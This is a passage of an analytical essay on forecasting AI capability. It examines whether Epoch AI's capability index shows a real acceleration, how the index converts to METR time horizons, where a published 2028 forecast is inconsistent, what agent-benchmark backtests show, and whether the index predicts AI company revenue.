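The shape of a trend can change with the unit. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have ECIs of 130, 144 and 158, a steady gain of 14 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the first model has a horizon of 10 minutes, that rule gives the others horizons of about 70 and 485 minutes. Measured this way, the gain is about 60 minutes in the first year and 415 in the second.

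Minutes are not obviously a better unit. METR's 50% time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between them would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

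A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. A smooth rescaling stretches the index by the same factor just before and just after the bend, so the ratio of the two slopes stays at 1.95. To remove the bend, the stretch factor would have to change abruptly at exactly the level that the best models had reached in 2024.

The essay argues that the ECI may have such a seam. Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. In the ECI fit, the slopes of these benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values. The index may therefore have shifted towards what the new models do best. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, shows no acceleration.

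METR's tasks are similarly divided. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects, which probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. The trend in time horizons bends at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks and start completing the longer ones. If the longer tasks do separate models more sharply, the same kind of artefact could have produced the bends in both the ECI and the time horizon, so the two measures do not independently confirm that progress accelerated.

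This evidence is far from conclusive, as the essay admits. New benchmarks could really have steeper slopes, and the fit could have allowed for that correctly. Older benchmarks might also have shallow slopes only because most results are for recent models, which score close to the maximum on those benchmarks.

The form of the common curve probably matters little. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% and got an almost identical fit, with an R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864. The essay also finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECIs and their ranks, so any reasonable curve should give broadly similar results. The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same form is more doubtful. Without it, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

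Several checks could narrow the disagreement:

- Refit the index with other curves and see whether the bend in 2024 survives. If it disappeared, that would count heavily against an acceleration. If it survived, that would count for less, because a shift in the skills tested could still explain it.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model. This excludes tests that researchers designed with that model's generation in mind, but leaves few unsaturated ones.
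- Compare developers who reached the same index level at different times. If the bend is in the scale, each developer's trend should bend at the same level. If progress sped up, the trends should bend at about the same date.

Analysts cannot settle the last of these with the record-setting models alone, because the non-reasoning records end at an ECI of 138 and the reasoning records begin at 137. They would also need the many weaker models in Epoch AI's table.

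### From capability to time horizon

A forecaster can avoid part of this dispute by converting the index into something with its own unit. Ho and colleagues give a formula for METR's 50% time horizon in minutes, where C is capability on their original scale:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4, with a capability C of 1.60, has an estimated time horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with 2.65, has one of about 3 hours. Because C is in the exponent, an error of only 0.3, or about 7 ECI points, changes the horizon by a factor of three. For Claude Fable 5, the two ends of the ECI's 90% interval imply horizons that differ by a factor of 2.7.

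Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to a random 60% of the models with a known time horizon and tested it on the remaining 40%. METR's results were not yet part of the index, so the test was not circular:

| Predictor | R² on the test models |
|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |

These differences are weaker evidence than they look because the test sets were small. About 26 models had both an index value and a time horizon, so the test set for the index contained about ten. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, a value of 0.85 from ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.96, which includes both 0.75 and 0.62. FrontierMath shared only about ten models with METR, which leaves about four for testing, and the interval for its R² runs from about 0.2 to almost 1. Ho and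 colleagues rightly put little weight on its apparent advantage.

A random split also barely tests extrapolation, which forecasting requires, because most test models had both older and newer models in the fitting set. Since the index and the time horizon both rise steadily with time, a line based on release date alone might also have had a high R². To find out what the index adds, a forecaster could fit both formulas to models released before a certain date and compare their errors on later ones.

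### The forecast for October 2028

Under the formula, the trend's gain of 0.55 units a year implies that time horizons grow by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The doubling time is then 4.1 months, or between 3.4 and 5.0 months over the trend's confidence interval. Ho and colleagues give about 5 months in their main text and about 4 in a footnote, but only the footnote figure matches their central estimate.

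Their forecast for October 2028 has a similar mismatch. They predict a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The main text gives a capability of 4.4 for that date and an appendix implies 4.5, but three years of growth at 0.55 from GPT-5's level would lead to 4.30. The formula gives quite different horizons for the three values:

| Capability | Hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Working weeks of 40 hours |
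|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.4 | 1,920 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 4.5 | 2,780 | 16.6 | 70 |

The 17-week forecast therefore matches a capability of 4.5 and weeks of 168 hours. But the ends of the published interval match growth of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year from GPT-5's 2.65. On that basis, the central forecast should have been about 8 weeks. The formula predicts how long people would work on a task, so 40-hour weeks are the more natural unit, which makes 8 calendar weeks equal to 33 working weeks.

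The interval is also too narrow, because it includes only the uncertainty in the trend. If the formula came from 16 models with an average capability of about 2.1, and fitted them as well as it fitted the test models, its slope of 3.69 would have a standard error of about 0.4. Extending the line to a capability of 4.30 would then add an error of up to a factor of seven in either direction, at 95% confidence. Even this estimate assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the data.

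Exponential growth makes some of this uncertainty matter less for predicting dates. The same essay on units mentions that AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon to lengths between about 3 and 125 years. The longest is about 42 times the shortest, but a trend that doubles every 4.1 months would cover that range in 22 months.

### METR's later measurements

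Two models released after Ho and colleagues collected their data allow a rough check. To use the formula, we first have to convert Epoch AI's published scores back to the original scale:

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 180 minutes | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 392 minutes | 719 minutes |

The formula predicted the increase quite well, giving a factor of 2.2 compared with a measured 2.5. Both predicted levels were too low, by factors of 1.6 and 1.8, which corresponds to three or four months of progress. METR has since moved to a new version of its tasks, so some of the gap may come from the measurements. Another possible cause is that Claude models are particularly strong in software, which makes up most of METR's tasks. Two models from one developer are not enough to separate these explanations.

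The formula is almost impossible to check for newer models. Above an ECI of about 161, it predicts horizons of more than 16 hours, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable with its current tasks. For Claude Fable 5.2, the formula predicts about 124 hours, or three working weeks.

### Forecasting agent benchmarks in two steps

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested the two-step approach more directly, with benchmark scores as the outcome. Of the six methods it compared, two predicted a score in one step from training compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. The measure was either the first principal component of scores on other benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users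 choose between two models' answers.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and repeatedly fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the next group. They counted only errors on models that were at the frontier. The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
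|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting the first component from release date, then predicting outcomes from that component, worked best, so the intermediate general measure helped here. But few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months, so this result is weak support for a forecast a year ahead. The first component also predicted better than the Elo rating when both started from known values, with errors of 6.8 and 8.0 points respectively across all models. Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless used Elo for their forecasts because nearly all leading models had a rating, while many lacked benchmark scores.

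Their forecasts for January 2026 depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public one reached 62%. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly developed scaffolds:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
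| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which was among the highest published results at the start of 2026. The forecast of 87% was several points too high, but the error was smaller than the 9.5 points typical of the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method did not account for reasoning models.

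The forecast may have missed partly because their curve levels off at 100%. Errors in a benchmark can make some tasks unsolvable, and if the true maximum were 93%, that alone would lower a forecast of 87% to 81%. The result is also weak evidence about longer forecasts. For RE-Bench, the 95% interval for when agents would match the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### From capability to revenue

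Revenue is a harder outcome to predict from an index, because it depends on prices, products and competition as well as capability. The growth rates in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cover the leading AI companies without Google's Gemini. We can compare them with the rise in the record ECI, using Epoch AI's table up to June 2026:

| Period | Rise in the record ECI | Revenue growth | ECI points per doubling of revenue |
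|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 points | 3.2 times | 9.8 |
| 2025 | 12.4 points | 4.7 times | 5.6 |
| 2026, at an annual rate | 15.0 points | 8 times | 5.0 |

A conversion based on 2024 would have predicted revenue growth by a factor of 2.4 in 2025, about half the actual factor. The index rose more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, but revenue grew faster. With only three periods, many explanations could fit, such as a lag between a model's release and its sales, or a threshold above which models become useful for paid work.

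Todd's explanation doesn't require the effect of capability to change. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. The record ECI contains no information about market shares, so a forecaster would do better to model the companies separately.

### When the mix of skills changes

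A conversion can also fail when the skills in an index start improving at different rates, even if the market and the way an outcome depends on each skill stay the same. Suppose an index averages software ability and mathematics, and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points of software ability but does not depend on mathematics. As long as both skills gain 14 points a year, the index also gains 14, and the horizon appears to double with every 5 points of the index, with an excellent fit.

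Now suppose developers shift their effort and models gain 20 points in mathematics and 8 in software. The index still rises by 14 points, and the old conversion predicts a horizon 7 times as long, but the real horizon only triples. A forecaster could not have foreseen this error from the index trend or the high R² on past models, because the two skills had always risen together.

The error can go in either direction, and it grows if the new mix lasts. After two years, the conversion would predict about 48-fold growth instead of 9-fold. Adding the gap between software ability and the general index as a second predictor would avoid the error in this example, but only if past models differed enough in that gap to reveal its effect. Models from developers with different priorities are the most useful for estimating that effect.

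Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same risk when a forecaster uses the index to predict an individual benchmark, and suggest that extrapolating that benchmark's own scores may sometimes be better. A forecaster of time horizons could likewise extrapolate METR's measurements directly. This avoids the conversion, but it relies on data from fewer models and cannot go beyond the lengths that METR can measure reliably. A forecaster can also make both forecasts and treat a growing gap between them as a sign that the conversion has stopped working.
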